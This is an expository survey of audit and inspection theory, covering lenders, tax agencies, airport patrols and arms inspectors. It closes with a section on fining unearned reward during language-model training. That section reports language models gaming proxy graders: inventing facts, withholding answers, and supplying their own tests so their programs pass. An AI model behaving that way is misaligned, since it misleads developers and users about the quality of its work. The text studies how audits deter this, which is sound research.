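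Counting a detected false claim as a full success makes sense when the lender checks before it pays. Detection is worth less if the lender catches the false claim only after paying. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti suggest the deterrence objective for cases where dealing with someone caught making a false claim is costly.

They also find that the best policy usually leaves some people faking. If applicants differ in how much they lose when caught, a uniform audit rate first deters those with the most to lose, and deterring the rest may cost more than it is worth. Checks can also wrongly flag honest people. In a simple version of the model where all fakers gain the same amount, the lender makes the most correct decisions at the lowest audit rate that deters them. Further checks deter no one and only lead to more false accusations. A lender that doesn't bear the harm of those accusations will prefer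 Becker's cheap combination of few checks and heavy penalties.

### People with several ways to cheat

If a lender checks only one feature, applicants can fake another. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) describes a similar problem with company tax in Ecuador. In 2011 and 2012, the tax authority sent almost 8,000 notices to firms whose reported revenue was lower than other sources indicated, such as their customers' purchase records. Most firms did not respond. Those that filed amended returns reported more revenue, and when the notice gave the authority's figure, over a third matched it exactly. But the firms that amended their returns also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue, so they paid little additional tax. They tended to raise costs that are hard to verify, most often "Other Administrative Costs".

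In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, a lender deters an applicant only if pΔ ≥ D for every feature the applicant could profitably fake. Checks on different features are therefore complements, so each is worth more when the others are in place.

For example, suppose applicants can fake their income, savings, employment or rental history. There are 600 would-be fakers, 100 for each of the six possible pairs of features, and each person can fake either feature in her pair. Her gain is half of what she would lose if caught, so the lender deters her by checking each of her two features 50% of the time. Otherwise, she fakes whichever one it checks less.

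| Average number of checks per application | People deterred if the lender covers as many features as it can at 50% | Fakers caught if it spreads checks evenly over all four |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 75 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 1.5 | 300 | 225 |
| 2 | 600 | 0, because all 600 are deterred |

Covering the first feature deters nobody, but covering the second deters 100 people, the third another 200 and the fourth another 300. Until the lender covers all four, it catches nobody, because everyone it has not deterred fakes a feature that it never checks. If it spreads its checks evenly, it catches 75 more people for each extra half check per application, until the checking rate reaches 50% and nobody fakes.

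With a budget of one check per application, the best plan depends on the lender's objective. A lender that wants deterrence should cover two features fully and ignore the other two, which deters 100 people. A lender that gives full credit for catches should spread its checks over all four features, which catches 150 people but deters nobody. With 1.5 checks per application, both lenders should cover three features.

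More checks can reduce the number of people caught without deterring anyone. Suppose Δ is 1 and an applicant would gain 0.9 by faking her savings or 0.65 by faking her income. If the lender checks savings 30% of the time and income 10% of the time, she would average 0.6 from faking savings and 0.55 from faking income, so she fakes her savings and has a 30% chance of getting caught. If the lender raises the rate for savings to 40%, she switches to faking her income, and her chance of getting caught falls to 10%.

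These examples assume that a large fake is no easier to detect than a small one. If small fakes are harder to detect, applicants may prefer to fake several features a little. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti give a formula under which a lender might catch a full-sized fake 40% of the time but a half-sized one only 10% of the time. Splitting the fake across two features would then cut the applicant's risk of being caught from 40% to 19%.

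### How hard it is to find the best plan

With four features, a lender can compare every combination, but with 100 features and a budget that covers 20, there are more than 500 billion billion. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that no shortcut is likely to work in every case. They draw a dot for each feature and a line for each would-be faker, joining the two features she can fake. To deter as many people as possible, the lender must choose a fixed number of dots with as many lines as possible between them. This problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast method that solves every large case, and most experts doubt that one exists. Under a standard assumption, no fast method can even guarantee a fixed fraction of the best result.

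The problem is hard because the lender has both a fixed budget and applicants whose options overlap. If the lender can instead buy any number of checks at a set price, checking one feature no longer leaves fewer checks for another. Complementarity then makes the problem easier, and Ebrahimi and Franceschetti give a fast method for finding the plan that best balances deterrence and cost.

That method fails under the outcome objective because raising the rate on one feature can push people towards features the lender checks less. Whether another fast method exists is an open question. With a fixed budget, the problem remains NP-hard if a catch earns a very small credit, but nobody has settled whether it is hard when a catch earns full credit. The proof for deterrence no longer applies because partial coverage always earns something under the outcome objective.

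Computational difficulty should not be a problem for a lender whose application form has only a few features. Even in large problems, simple rules can do well if the structure is favourable. In *When Simple is Near Optimal in Security Games*, Jalota and Ostrovsky (2024) study an administrator who assigns officers to locations and fines people who commit fraud there. Finding the best assignment is NP-hard, whether the administrator wants the highest payoff or the most revenue. But simple greedy rules achieve at least half of the best result. With one extra officer, they do at least as well as the best assignment without that officer.

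### Benefit claims and the worst equilibrium

Public agencies that provide housing or cash also rely partly on what applicants say about themselves. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) looks for the audit rule that gives people the least incentive to lie. If everyone whose score passes a threshold gets the benefit, the agency should use the same audit rate for all successful applicants who could have gained by lying, and skip those who must be telling the truth. If it audited some claims less often than others, applicants would be most tempted to make those claims falsely, so it should shift audits towards them until all lies are equally unattractive.

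The wage statements in the income tax example reduced the number of audits needed in the same way, by ruling out people who could not have been lying. Identifying those people can be NP-hard when many features interact.

This rule is based on whether one person would lie if everyone else were honest. But an audit rule may have several equilibria, some with more lying than others. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) instead judge each rule by the equilibrium that is worst for the agency.

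In one example, half of the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. An audit costs 1, and anyone it catches falsely claiming 2 has to pay 4. If the agency audits fewer than 25% of claims for 2, everyone claims 2, and if it audits more than 25%, everyone is honest. At exactly 25%, people entitled to 1 do equally well by lying or being honest, so any number of them may lie. The agency's net benefit per applicant is then 0.25 in the worst case, compared with almost 1.88 at a slightly higher audit rate.

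An auditor who sets the rate exactly at pΔ = D therefore risks a large loss to save very little. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti avoid this problem by assuming that indifferent applicants do what the lender prefers. Real applicants may not, so it is safer to treat the paper's deterrent rates as minimums and check slightly more often.

Das and colleagues also compare an agency that looks after its own finances with one that maximises social welfare. The first counts fines as income and payments as losses. The second ignores both, because they only move money from one party to another, and weighs the benefits of accurate claims against the cost of audits. In their simulations, the agency concerned with its finances audits more and tolerates fewer false claims, mainly because it loses more from a false claim than society as a whole does.

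An agency might hope to do better by waiting to see how many people make each claim before it sets its audit rates. Das and colleagues prove that such adaptation brings no advantage under three conditions:

- The agency can buy any number of audits at a set price.
- No single applicant noticeably changes the overall pattern of claims.
- Penalties rise no faster than payments, so if one claim pays twice as much as another, the penalty for making it falsely is at most twice as large.

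A rule requiring cheats to repay the money plus a fixed fee meets the third condition. Virginia penalizes unpaid road tolls this way, with a fee of up to $100.

Applicants care only about the audit rates they end up facing, so fixed rates can produce any pattern of claims that an adaptive rule can. An adaptive rule can rule out bad equilibria, for example by threatening to audit everyone if the claims look suspicious. But under these conditions the agency can do the same with fixed rates, by setting them slightly away from the points where applicants are indifferent. If penalties rise faster than payments, the best equilibrium may involve applicants telling several different lies, and the proof no longer works.

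When the number of audits is limited, Das and colleagues consider only adaptive rules, because an agency that allocates its audits in advance may set aside more for one type of claim than it receives claims of that type. Even an adaptive rule needs a budget large enough to deter lying when everyone else lies. Suppose 1,000 people apply in the example with payments of 1 and 2. If everyone is honest, 500 people claim 2, and auditing 25% of them takes 125 audits. If everyone claims 2, the same rate takes 250. With 250 audits or fewer, universal lying can sustain itself, just as widespread cheating could when the tax agency had money for only 300 audits. With 251, the agency can promise to carry out 125 audits if 500 people claim 2, and to use all 251 on those claims if more do. Applicants then do better by being honest however many others lie, so the agency never has to use the other 126 audits.

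## Airport patrols and arms inspections: guarding against a single violation

A lender expects many false claims and can absorb the loss when a few get through, but airport police worry about a single attack that may never come. Game theorists model the police's problem as a security game, in which an attacker who knows how the defender randomizes patrols picks one target to strike. Kim and colleagues propose this kind of game for AI oversight.

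### Two targets and one patrol

Suppose an attacker can choose between a target worth 4 to him and one worth 1. He gains nothing if he meets the patrol, and the defender loses whatever he gains. If the only patrol guards the more valuable target with probability c and the other target the rest of the time, the attacker expects to gain 4(1 − c) from attacking the first and c from attacking the second. He will choose whichever is higher, so the defender does best to make them equal, which happens when c is 0.8.

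| Coverage of the larger target | Coverage of the smaller target | Where he attacks | His expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Smaller | 1 |
| 50% | 50% | Larger | 2 |
| 80% | 20% | Either | 0.8 |

None of these plans deters the attacker. Randomness still helps the defender, because an attacker who knows where the patrol will be can go to the other target. But covering both targets equally is worse than not randomizing, since it leaves the larger target open half the time.

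A small change in coverage can greatly change the chance of catching the attacker. At 79% coverage of the larger target, he attacks it and the patrol catches him 79% of the time. At 81%, he switches to the smaller target and the patrol catches him only 19% of the time. The expected damage is almost the same in both cases (0.84 and 0.81), so a defender who places any real value on catching him should keep coverage of the larger target slightly below 80%.

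Now suppose the attacker can also stay at home, and that he loses 4 if the patrol catches him. Attacking a target worth V no longer pays if its coverage is at least V/(V + 4), which is the deterrent audit rate from the tax models. The larger target needs 50% coverage and the smaller one 20%. Together they take up 70% of the patrol's time, so the defender can deter the attack and use the other 30% for something else. (As with audit rates, she should go slightly above both figures in practice.)

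If the defender uses the whole patrol anyway, any plan that covers the larger target between 50% and 80% of the time will deter the attacker. The 80% plan, which was best when an attack was certain, is at the edge of this range. Covering the larger target about 62% of the time and the smaller one 38% makes attacking as unattractive as possible, with an expected loss to the attacker of 0.92 at either target. This split is a safer choice if the defender is unsure how much the attacker fears capture.

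The US Federal Air Marshals Service, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have used security games to plan patrols. Kim and colleagues report that this has saved the US government more than $100 million. The saving doesn't show whether the patrols deterred anyone, and deterrence would be hard to measure because attacks are so rare.

### Choosing the punishment as well

Airport police have little say in what happens to an attacker they catch, but an employer can decide how severely to punish its staff. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) adds this choice to a security game. Its main example is a hospital that checks whether employees have looked at patients' records without a good reason. The hospital commits to a probability of checking each access and to a level of punishment. It would rather find a violation itself than have a journalist or the government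 discover it.

In this model, the threat of heavy fines harms the hospital even if it never catches anyone, because the threat creates a fearful workplace and may lower productivity. That removes much of the appeal of Becker's cheap combination of few checks and harsh penalties. The hospital has to weigh the harm from a harsher threat against the savings from fewer checks.

In the two-target example, a defender who loses something by punishing the attacker could set a milder penalty and use her spare patrol time to make up for it. If the attacker loses only 2 when caught, the larger target needs two thirds of the patrol and the smaller one needs a third, so deterring him takes exactly one patrol. With any smaller loss, one patrol would not be enough.

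Finding the best combination is harder than solving an ordinary security game. As the punishment increases, the hospital's overall result may improve, worsen and then improve again, so a simple search can stop at the wrong level. Blocki and colleagues give a reasonably fast method that comes as close to the best result as the user wants.

### One inspection and two periods

Arms inspectors also face a single adversary, but they have to choose when to look as well as where. In 1962, Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, analysed an inspection game with arms control in mind, particularly a treaty banning nuclear tests. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) describes it as probably the first true inspection game in the open literature. In Dresher's game, the inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods. The other side can count her visits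 and violates at most once.

The smallest version has two periods and one inspection. The violator gains 1 if he escapes and loses b if the inspector catches him. She inspects in the first period with probability p, and he sees whether she did.

Suppose first that he is determined to violate at some point. If he acts early, he expects (1 − p) − pb. If he waits, he is safe when the inspector has already used her inspection, but she is certain to catch him when she hasn't, so he expects p − (1 − p)b. Her best choice of p makes these equal, so p is 1/2 whatever the penalty, and she catches him half the time.

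Now suppose he may also decide not to violate. If he waits and the inspector has not yet come, he gives up and gets 0 instead of losing b. Waiting is therefore worth p to him, and the two options are equal when

(1 − p) − pb = p, which means p = 1/(2 + b)

With a penalty of 4, the inspector should use her inspection in the first period only one time in six. If she still has it in the second period, the threat of it will deter the inspectee from violating. Once she has used it, he can violate without risk of inspection.

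The two schedules do quite different things when b is 4.

| Chance of an early inspection | Chance of catching a violator who must act | Chance that a violator who may abstain goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 50% |
| Slightly over 1/6 | 17% | 17% |

The inspection schedule that best catches a determined violator triples the chance of a violation by someone who could have been deterred, while the schedule that deters best cuts the chance of catching a determined violator by two thirds. An inspector who doesn't know whether she faces someone determined or someone deterrable has to decide whether it would be worse to miss the first or fail to deter the second.

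In the bottom right-hand case, the violator acts only after the inspector has used up her inspection, so she never catches him. This outcome depends on commitment, which Michael Maschler introduced to the theory in 1966. He also assumed that catching a violation is bad for the inspector because it means the treaty has failed, though missing one is worse.

Suppose the inspector loses 1 if she misses a violation and 0.5 if she catches one. If she can't commit to an inspection plan in advance, she will inspect early only if she thinks an early violation is likely enough, so in equilibrium the potential violator has to violate early two thirds of the time. Overall, he violates 72% of the time and she catches him 11% of the time. If she can commit, he violates 17% of the time, although the chance of an early inspection is essentially the same.

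Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, allows the violator to act more than once. For example, he might steal nuclear material in several small amounts, with the last theft worth the most because it completes a bomb. Von Stengel proves that if the penalty for each theft is proportional to what the thief would have gained from it, the inspector's best schedule depends only on the penalty and on how many periods and inspections are left. She doesn't need to guess how far the thief has got, even though she doesn't learn about thefts in periods when she wasn't there.

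With a single inspection, every period except the last has the same chance of an inspection, and the chance in the last period is 1 + b times as high. Over 12 months with a penalty of b = 4, the inspector would inspect in each of the first 11 months with probability 1/16 and in the last with probability 5/16.

### One plan for both aims

The two aims conflict in the two-period game, but according to a well-known argument, an inspector can often pursue both with the same plan. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995), a survey of the field, presents inspection as an extension of a statistical test. Unlike in an ordinary test, an adversary chooses what there is to find, so the inspector has to consider the violation that her plan is most likely to miss. If β is the chance that she misses it, a natural rule for catching violators is to choose the plan with the lowest β.

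Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, show when this rule also serves deterrence. If the violator gains d by escaping and loses b if caught, his best violation is worth

dβ − b(1 − β)

This amount falls as β falls, so any change that makes his best violation easier to catch also makes it less attractive. Leaving false alarms aside, he obeys the rules if β is at most b/(b + d). The chance of catching him is then at least d/(b + d), which is the same deterrent audit rate as before.

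The inspector can use one plan for both deterrence and detection. Suppose one plan has at least a 40% chance of catching any violation and another has at least a 60% chance. If it takes a 50% chance of being caught to deter the violator, only the second plan deters him. If it takes 70%, neither plan does, but the second is more likely to catch him when he makes his best choice. If it takes 30%, both plans deter him. The second plan is never worse, so she can choose it without knowing what he stands to gain or lose.

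Avenhaus and Okada rely on these assumptions:

- The inspector announces her plan in advance and sticks to it.
- The other side decides at the start whether to violate and how, and can't change course later.
- The total size of the violation is fixed, though the violator can choose how to spread it over time.
- Gains and losses depend on whether the inspector catches the violation, but not on when she does or on what form it takes.

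They also allow for false alarms, which hurt both sides. The inspector first finds the plan with the lowest β for each rate of false alarms. She then picks the rate at which the other side is just willing to obey. She therefore searches for the best plan in the same way under both aims, and deterrence affects only how many false alarms she accepts.

Avenhaus and Krieger obtain a similar result when timing matters. In one of their examples, the operator of a nuclear facility gains d for every quarter that a violation goes unnoticed and loses b when inspectors find it. A thorough inspection at the end of the year always finds any violation. The inspectors can also make one interim visit, after the first, second or third quarter, and the operator has to choose when to start the violation without knowing when they will come.

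The best schedule uses the three dates with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. The expected time to detection is then at most 11/6 quarters, or five and a half months, whenever the operator starts a violation. With equal probabilities, or with a visit every year at the halfway point, he could expect to go undetected for six months. If b is more than 11/6 times d, he obeys. Many other schedules would then deter him too, but the one that detects violations soonest is always among them. Avenhaus and Krieger call this kind of plan robust and consider it useful in practice because inspectors can often estimate b and d only very roughly.

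A similar calculation shows how thorough each visit needs to be. Suppose the facility stores spent fuel in 100 sealed casks, and inspectors want the expected time to detection to be six months. They can achieve this by checking 84 seals on one interim visit, 50 on each of two visits, or 46 on each of three. One visit requires the fewest checks, even before counting travel. The operator's incentives depend only on the expected delay, so on these assumptions all three options deter him equally.

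In other cases, inspectors must detect a violation before a deadline. The IAEA has estimated how long it would take to turn different materials into the metal parts of a nuclear weapon, from seven days for metallic plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium. In models with such deadlines, catching a violation late is the same as missing it. *Timely inspection and deterrence* applies the usual test of deterrence to these cases, namely whether a potential violator expects to gain less by breaking the rules than by keeping them.

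*Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter of the textbook *Compliance Quantified*, raises an obvious objection to plans that assume a violation will occur: inspected parties nearly always obey. It replies that an analysis of deterrence "legitimizes" the earlier results.

### Where the two aims separate

The argument for a single plan applies to an inspector who wants a good chance of catching a violation if there is one. Such an inspector has no reason to invite an attack. The argument does not apply to an inspector who wants as many catches as possible, like the police in Ichihashi's model. In the two-target game with a loss of 4, that inspector would cover the larger target 49% of the time instead of 50%, so that the attacker would strike and she would catch him about half the time.

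The argument also assumes that there is only one violation to prevent. In Lazear's tax example, spreading 10 checks evenly over 100 items gave the lowest worst-case chance of a miss, but concentrating them on 49 named items deterred more violations. Concentrating the checks worked because the taxpayer was tempted by each item separately. If she wanted to cheat only once, she would pick an item that was not on the list, and the checks would neither deter nor catch her. Against a single violation, spreading the checks evenly is best for both deterrence and detection. It deters her completely if the agency has slightly more than 20 checks, and not at all if it has fewer.

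When some targets are more attractive than others, the plan with the lowest chance of a miss may fail to deter. In the earlier two-target game, with a loss of 2 for an attacker who is caught, covering each target half the time gives at least a 50% chance of catching him, the highest any plan can guarantee. But the larger target is so valuable that he attacks it anyway. Covering it two thirds of the time and the smaller target one third deters him, although the worst-case chance of a miss rises from 50% to 67%. To deter him, the defender has to minimise the attacker's expected gain, which is the same as minimising the chance of a miss only if the stakes are equal everywhere.

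The conflict becomes sharper when the defender can't deter the attacker at all. Suppose the attacker again loses 4 if caught, but the patrol is available only 60% of the time, and deterring him would take 70%. He is indifferent between the two targets if the patrol covers the larger one about 46% of the time and the smaller one about 14%.

| Change in coverage | Where he attacks | Chance of catching him | Expected damage |
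|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly more for the larger target | Smaller | 14% | 0.86 |
| Slightly less for the larger target | Larger | 46% | 2.15 |

A defender who wants to limit the damage steers the attacker towards the smaller target, where she will probably miss him, while one who mainly wants to catch him leaves the larger target slightly more exposed. In the first version of the game, she could greatly improve her chance of catching him with almost no increase in expected damage, because he didn't mind getting caught and his gain was exactly her loss. Here, doing so more than doubles the expected damage. That could still be worthwhile if one catch would prevent many later attacks, a possibility this game leaves out.

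An inspector who oversees several parties with different incentives has a related problem. Avenhaus and Krieger explain that choosing a required chance of detection is equivalent to estimating what a State would gain and lose by cheating when there is a single State, but not when there are several with different incentives, because a chance of detection that deters one may not deter another. Some IAEA administrators nevertheless wanted to avoid judging States' incentives, and the statistician Carl Bennett remarked that they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem".

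False alarms weaken the argument in two ways. First, they penalise parties that obey, which makes obedience less attractive. Suppose a violator gains 1 if undetected and loses 4 if caught, so a 20% chance of detection deters him. If an honest party also has a 10% chance of a false alarm that costs it 2, the required chance of detection rises to 24%. Second, the best schedule for catching a violator may then depend on gains and losses that the inspector doesn't know. For several of the games they study, Avenhaus and Krieger can show that one plan suits both aims only if there are no false alarms. If inspectors applied the formula that assumes a violation is certain to a party that would obey, the result could be an inspection date before the year begins, or a probability above 100%.

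False alarms also make commitment more important. In a game from *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), an inspector decides whether to verify at the same time as a State decides whether to obey. If the State were certain to obey, verifying could only produce false alarms, so she would stop. Suppose verification has an 80% chance of detecting a violation and a 5% chance of a false alarm, and that she loses as much from a false alarm as she gains by catching a violation instead of missing it. The State then violates about 6% of the time. If she credibly announces her test and keeps to it, the State obeys.

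The two-period game drops a different assumption, that the violator decides at the start. He watches the inspector and acts when he sees she has no inspections left. If he couldn't see whether she had come in the first period, inspecting early with probability 1/2 would serve both aims. He would face a 50% chance of being caught in either period, and with a penalty of 4, a 20% chance is enough to deter him. Avenhaus and Krieger mention remote surveillance as one kind of inspection the inspected party may not be able to observe.

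Regular fare dodgers on public transport have a similar advantage. In 1997, Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. In Avenhaus's model of ticket checks, fines should exactly cover the cost of inspections. Avenhaus thinks one reason for the shortfall is that people who never buy tickets recognise the inspectors before a check. Low revenue could also mean that most passengers were paying their fares.

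Over longer periods too, inspections deter less if the violator can see them. Suppose an inspector has three inspections for 12 months and the penalty is again 4. If the violator can't see her visits, choosing three months at random gives him a 25% chance of getting caught in any month, which is enough to deter him. If he can see them, von Stengel's formula gives a 22% chance that she will run out before the end of the year, even with the best schedule. He obeys until she has used her last inspection, then violates.

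The inspector can solve this problem without hiding her visits if her budget is flexible. Each month, she could inspect with a probability of slightly over 20%, regardless of how many inspections she has already made. The violator could then learn nothing from a recent visit about the risk of inspection next month, and he would never find it worthwhile to act. She would make about 2.4 inspections a year on average, fewer than the three she has now, but in about one year in five she would need more than three.

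## Fines for unearned reward in language-model training

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) adapt Allingham and Sandmo's model of tax evasion to language-model training. They audit outputs during training and fine those that scored better than they deserved. Training is much more like tax enforcement than arms inspection, because developers can see hundreds of thousands of a model's outputs in a day, penalise any of them and watch the later ones change, while an arms inspector may work for decades without finding a violation.

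### Scores that quality does not back

Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. People can't grade that many answers quickly enough, so the grader is usually a reward model, a second network that has learned to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The reward model makes mistakes, and the training algorithm rewards an answer that exploits a mistake just as much as a good one.

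Wang and colleagues measure the problem by comparing two scores. A smaller reward model, the proxy, does the routine scoring. A more trusted "gold" score, the average of two larger reward models' scores, stands in for true quality. The researchers express both scores in standard deviations and call the proxy score minus the gold score "rent", the economist's term for income that reflects no useful contribution.

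In training without audits, 41% to 66% of the rise in proxy score was rent, depending on the combination of model and proxy. Its form depended on what the proxy overrated. One proxy gave high scores to confident detail, and models trained with it invented facts about nonexistent laws, novels and towns in 97% to 100% of tests. Another rewarded displays of diligence, and two kinds of model trained with it left 67% and 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

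### An audit inside the training loop

Write z for the proxy score, g for the gold score and r = z − g for the rent. With probability 1 − p, nobody audits the output and it earns z. With probability p, it earns

g − F × max(0, r − τ)

The first term works like a bill for back taxes, since it takes away the unearned part of the output's score. The second is a fine at rate F on any rent above a tolerance τ. Before reinforcement learning began, 90% of the model's outputs had rent within that tolerance.

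A model gains 1 from one more unit of rent above the tolerance if there is no audit and loses F if there is one. The extra unit is therefore unprofitable on average once the audit rate p exceeds 1/(1 + F), and at exactly that rate the model breaks even. This is the deterrent audit rate from the income tax models. Wang and colleagues tested three combinations with the same expected fine, pF = 1: a 2% audit rate with F = 50, 5% with F = 20, and 20% with F = 5. The deterrent rates for these fines are 1.96%, 4.8% and 16.7%, so all three combinations make extra rent slightly unprofitable. In shorter trial runs, expected fines of 0.1 and 0.3, which leave extra rent profitable, closed only 17% and 20% of the gap in rent between no audits and gold scores for every output. An expected fine of 1 closed 44%.

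The audited model was Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, and the proxy came from the same base model. Each run had 600 steps, and at each step the model wrote eight answers to each of 64 prompts, or about 307,000 answers per run. Each combination had three runs with different random seeds. Because audits feed the gold score into training, it isn't a neutral measure of the result. Two language models from another family therefore compared the trained model's answers to 300 prompts with its answers before reinforcement learning. The main outcome is the win rate, the share of comparisons that the trained model's answers won.

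Training has the two features that make tax audits deter: many repetitions and a penalty that changes behaviour. The fine can work without fear or even awareness of it. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which also applies deterrence theory to language models, uses "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely. Taxpayers respond to the audit rate they think they face, whereas the audits that actually occur shape the model.

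Developers can also commit to an audit rate more easily than a tax agency can, because they can write it into the training code and leave it there. An answer that escapes an audit during training harms nobody directly. Catching it matters only for its effect on later answers, so the developers' aim is deterrence. The same parameters produce every answer, so a fine on one answer can change all the others, and the tax researchers' distinction between specific and general deterrence largely disappears.

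### Frequent mild fines and rare severe ones

Becker's theory predicts that for risk-neutral offenders, the three combinations should deter equally well. In training, however, they did not produce equally good answers.

| Audit rate | Fine rate, F | Win rate | Share of proxy gain that was rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% | 41% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
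| 5% | None, back tax only | 68.0% | 37% |
| 8.2%, targeted | 20 | 73.1% | 5% |

Across the three combinations with equal expected fines, the win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Nearly all of the rise came between audit rates of 2% and 5%. Quadrupling the audit rate from 5% to 20% added half a percentage point, though three runs per combination are too few to be sure of the curve's shape.

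The rare, severe fines reduced rent, halving its share of the proxy gain as the 5% audits did, but the answers hardly improved. Becker's prediction therefore fits the amount of cheating better than it fits the quality of what the model learns to do instead.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise. Their training algorithm compares each answer's score with the average for the other seven answers to the same prompt. Suppose all eight have a gold score of 1 and rent of 1.5, and the tolerance is 1. An unaudited answer scores 2.5. If one is audited and F is 50, it scores −24, which is 26.5 below the others. The other seven are just as bad, but each is now 3.8 above the average it is compared with, so training makes it more likely. With F = 5, the audited answer scores only 4 below the others, and each of them is 0.6 above its comparison average.

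These errors would average out over enough audits, but a 2% rate covers only about 10 of the 512 answers in each step, and at the start of training only about one of those 10 would exceed the tolerance. In the actual runs, the most extreme comparison was −28.7 at the 2% rate and −7.5 at the 20% rate. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning under safety constraints, warns more generally that large penalties can make updates noisier and behaviour overly cautious. Becker attributed a similar pattern among felons to a taste for risk, but noise can produce it in a model that has no attitude to risk.

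The test also slightly favours frequent audits, because the expected back tax rises with the audit rate while the expected fine is the same in all three combinations. A further unit of rent above the tolerance yields a gain of 1 but brings an average penalty of 1.02 at the 2% audit rate and 1.20 at the 20% rate. The net loss is small in both cases but ten times as large at 20%. The fine rate at 20% would have to be about 4.1 instead of 5 to match the total expected penalty at 2%.

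All the audit runs used one model and one proxy, and the model is tiny by current standards. The tests for invented facts covered only models trained without audits, so it is unclear whether fines would have stopped the fabrication.

### Deterrence or extra information

A tax audit corrects one return, but an audit in training also gives the model a better signal of what a good answer looks like, which may help a lot. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a small model to replace a string of digits according to given rules, using a checker that looked only at the last two digits. The checker came to accept 99.4% of the model's answers, though only 2.2% of all answers were correct. When they audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to steer training away from the errors, 95.2% were correct.

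Moya and colleagues also prove that without audits, no analysis of the training record is guaranteed to show whether the accepted answers include errors, because the record would look exactly the same if the checker were perfect. A developer who wants to reduce such errors without losing correct answers therefore needs information from outside the checker.

To separate this effect from deterrence, Wang and colleagues ran audits with the back tax but no fine. At a 5% audit rate, the back tax alone raised the win rate by 1.4 points, compared with 4.3 points with the fine added. They conclude that deterrence accounts for most of the gain.

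That seems right for the 5% audits, but it doesn't explain why frequent audits beat rare ones. At the 20% rate, the model gets four times as many gold scores, and those alone might produce much of the 4.8-point gain. A run with a 20% audit rate and no fine would help test this.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison between withholding the reward for cheating and fining it. Its models learn to write programs and can cheat by supplying their own tests instead of solving the problem. An audit runs the real tests. In one set of three runs, the researchers audited every program that passed an easier check and gave caught cheats the same score as honest failures. By the end of training, 21%, 1% and 8% of the outputs still contained cheats. When the researchers scored caught cheats well below honest failures, the cheating stopped.

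The audits revealed the same information in both cases, so the fine caused the difference in results. This algorithm also compares answers to the same problem with each other. If every program that passed cheated, and an audit lowers their scores to the score for failure, all the answers tie and training does not push the model away from cheating.

### When random audits are enough

Wang and colleagues also tried a targeted audit. A second proxy, from a different family of models, scored every answer, and they audited those that the main proxy rated much higher than the second one did. The idea is that a high score from only one proxy probably reflects that proxy's quirks. They set the threshold to audit 5% of the original model's answers, but the share rose to 8.2% as training changed the model. Random audits have the practical advantage of keeping this share fixed.

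The targeted rule raised the win rate by 0.26 points per thousand audits. Random audits raised it by 0.28 points per thousand at the 5% rate, but by only 0.08 at the 20% rate. Because returns fall so quickly, it is fairer to compare the two methods at the same audit rate, 8.2%. Interpolating the random results to that rate gives a win rate of about 71.1%, two points below the targeted rule. A gap of that size could be chance, so the experiment does not settle whether targeting is better. Judges also preferred the answers from the targeted runs, but the average gold score of those answers was no higher than without audits.

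Li and colleagues found that targeted audits reduced cheating much more than random audits. They began with a model that cheated in about a quarter of its attempts at programming problems, and they could audit a third of the programs that passed the easy check. With random audits, the model cheated in 36% to 52% of its outputs at the end of training, compared with 53% without audits. With targeted audits and the same penalty, cheating fell to nearly zero within about ten steps in all three runs. The targeted method also needed only about half as many audits, because the number of audits was a share of passing programs, which became rarer as cheating fell.

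The audit rule checks all the passing programs for a problem together, starting with the problems on which the fewest attempts pass. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem. The training algorithm gives a cheat a boost of 3.75 if it is the only program that passes, compared with 0.56 if it is one of 12. Auditing the lone cheat therefore removes more of the reward for cheating.

The deterrent audit rate helps to reconcile the two experiments. In the programming task, a passing program earned 3.5, an honest failure 0.5 and a caught cheat −2.5. A model that couldn't solve a problem would gain 3 by cheating undetected and lose 3 if caught, so the deterrent rate was 50%. Random audits covered only a third of passing programs, which was below the deterrent rate on every problem. The targeted rule concentrated the same budget on chosen problems, as Lazear recommended for a road with too few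 police, and audited those problems completely. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, random audits already just exceeded the deterrent rate, so targeting had less to add.

If this explanation is right, a heavier fine should make random audits work. Li and colleagues used one in a second task, an arithmetic puzzle, where they audited 28% of passing answers at random. The fine was large enough to lower the deterrent rate to 14%. Cheating fell below 1%, but the models solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new problems than models trained with targeted audits and a milder fine. The severe fine used with the 2% audits had also deterred cheating but reduced quality.

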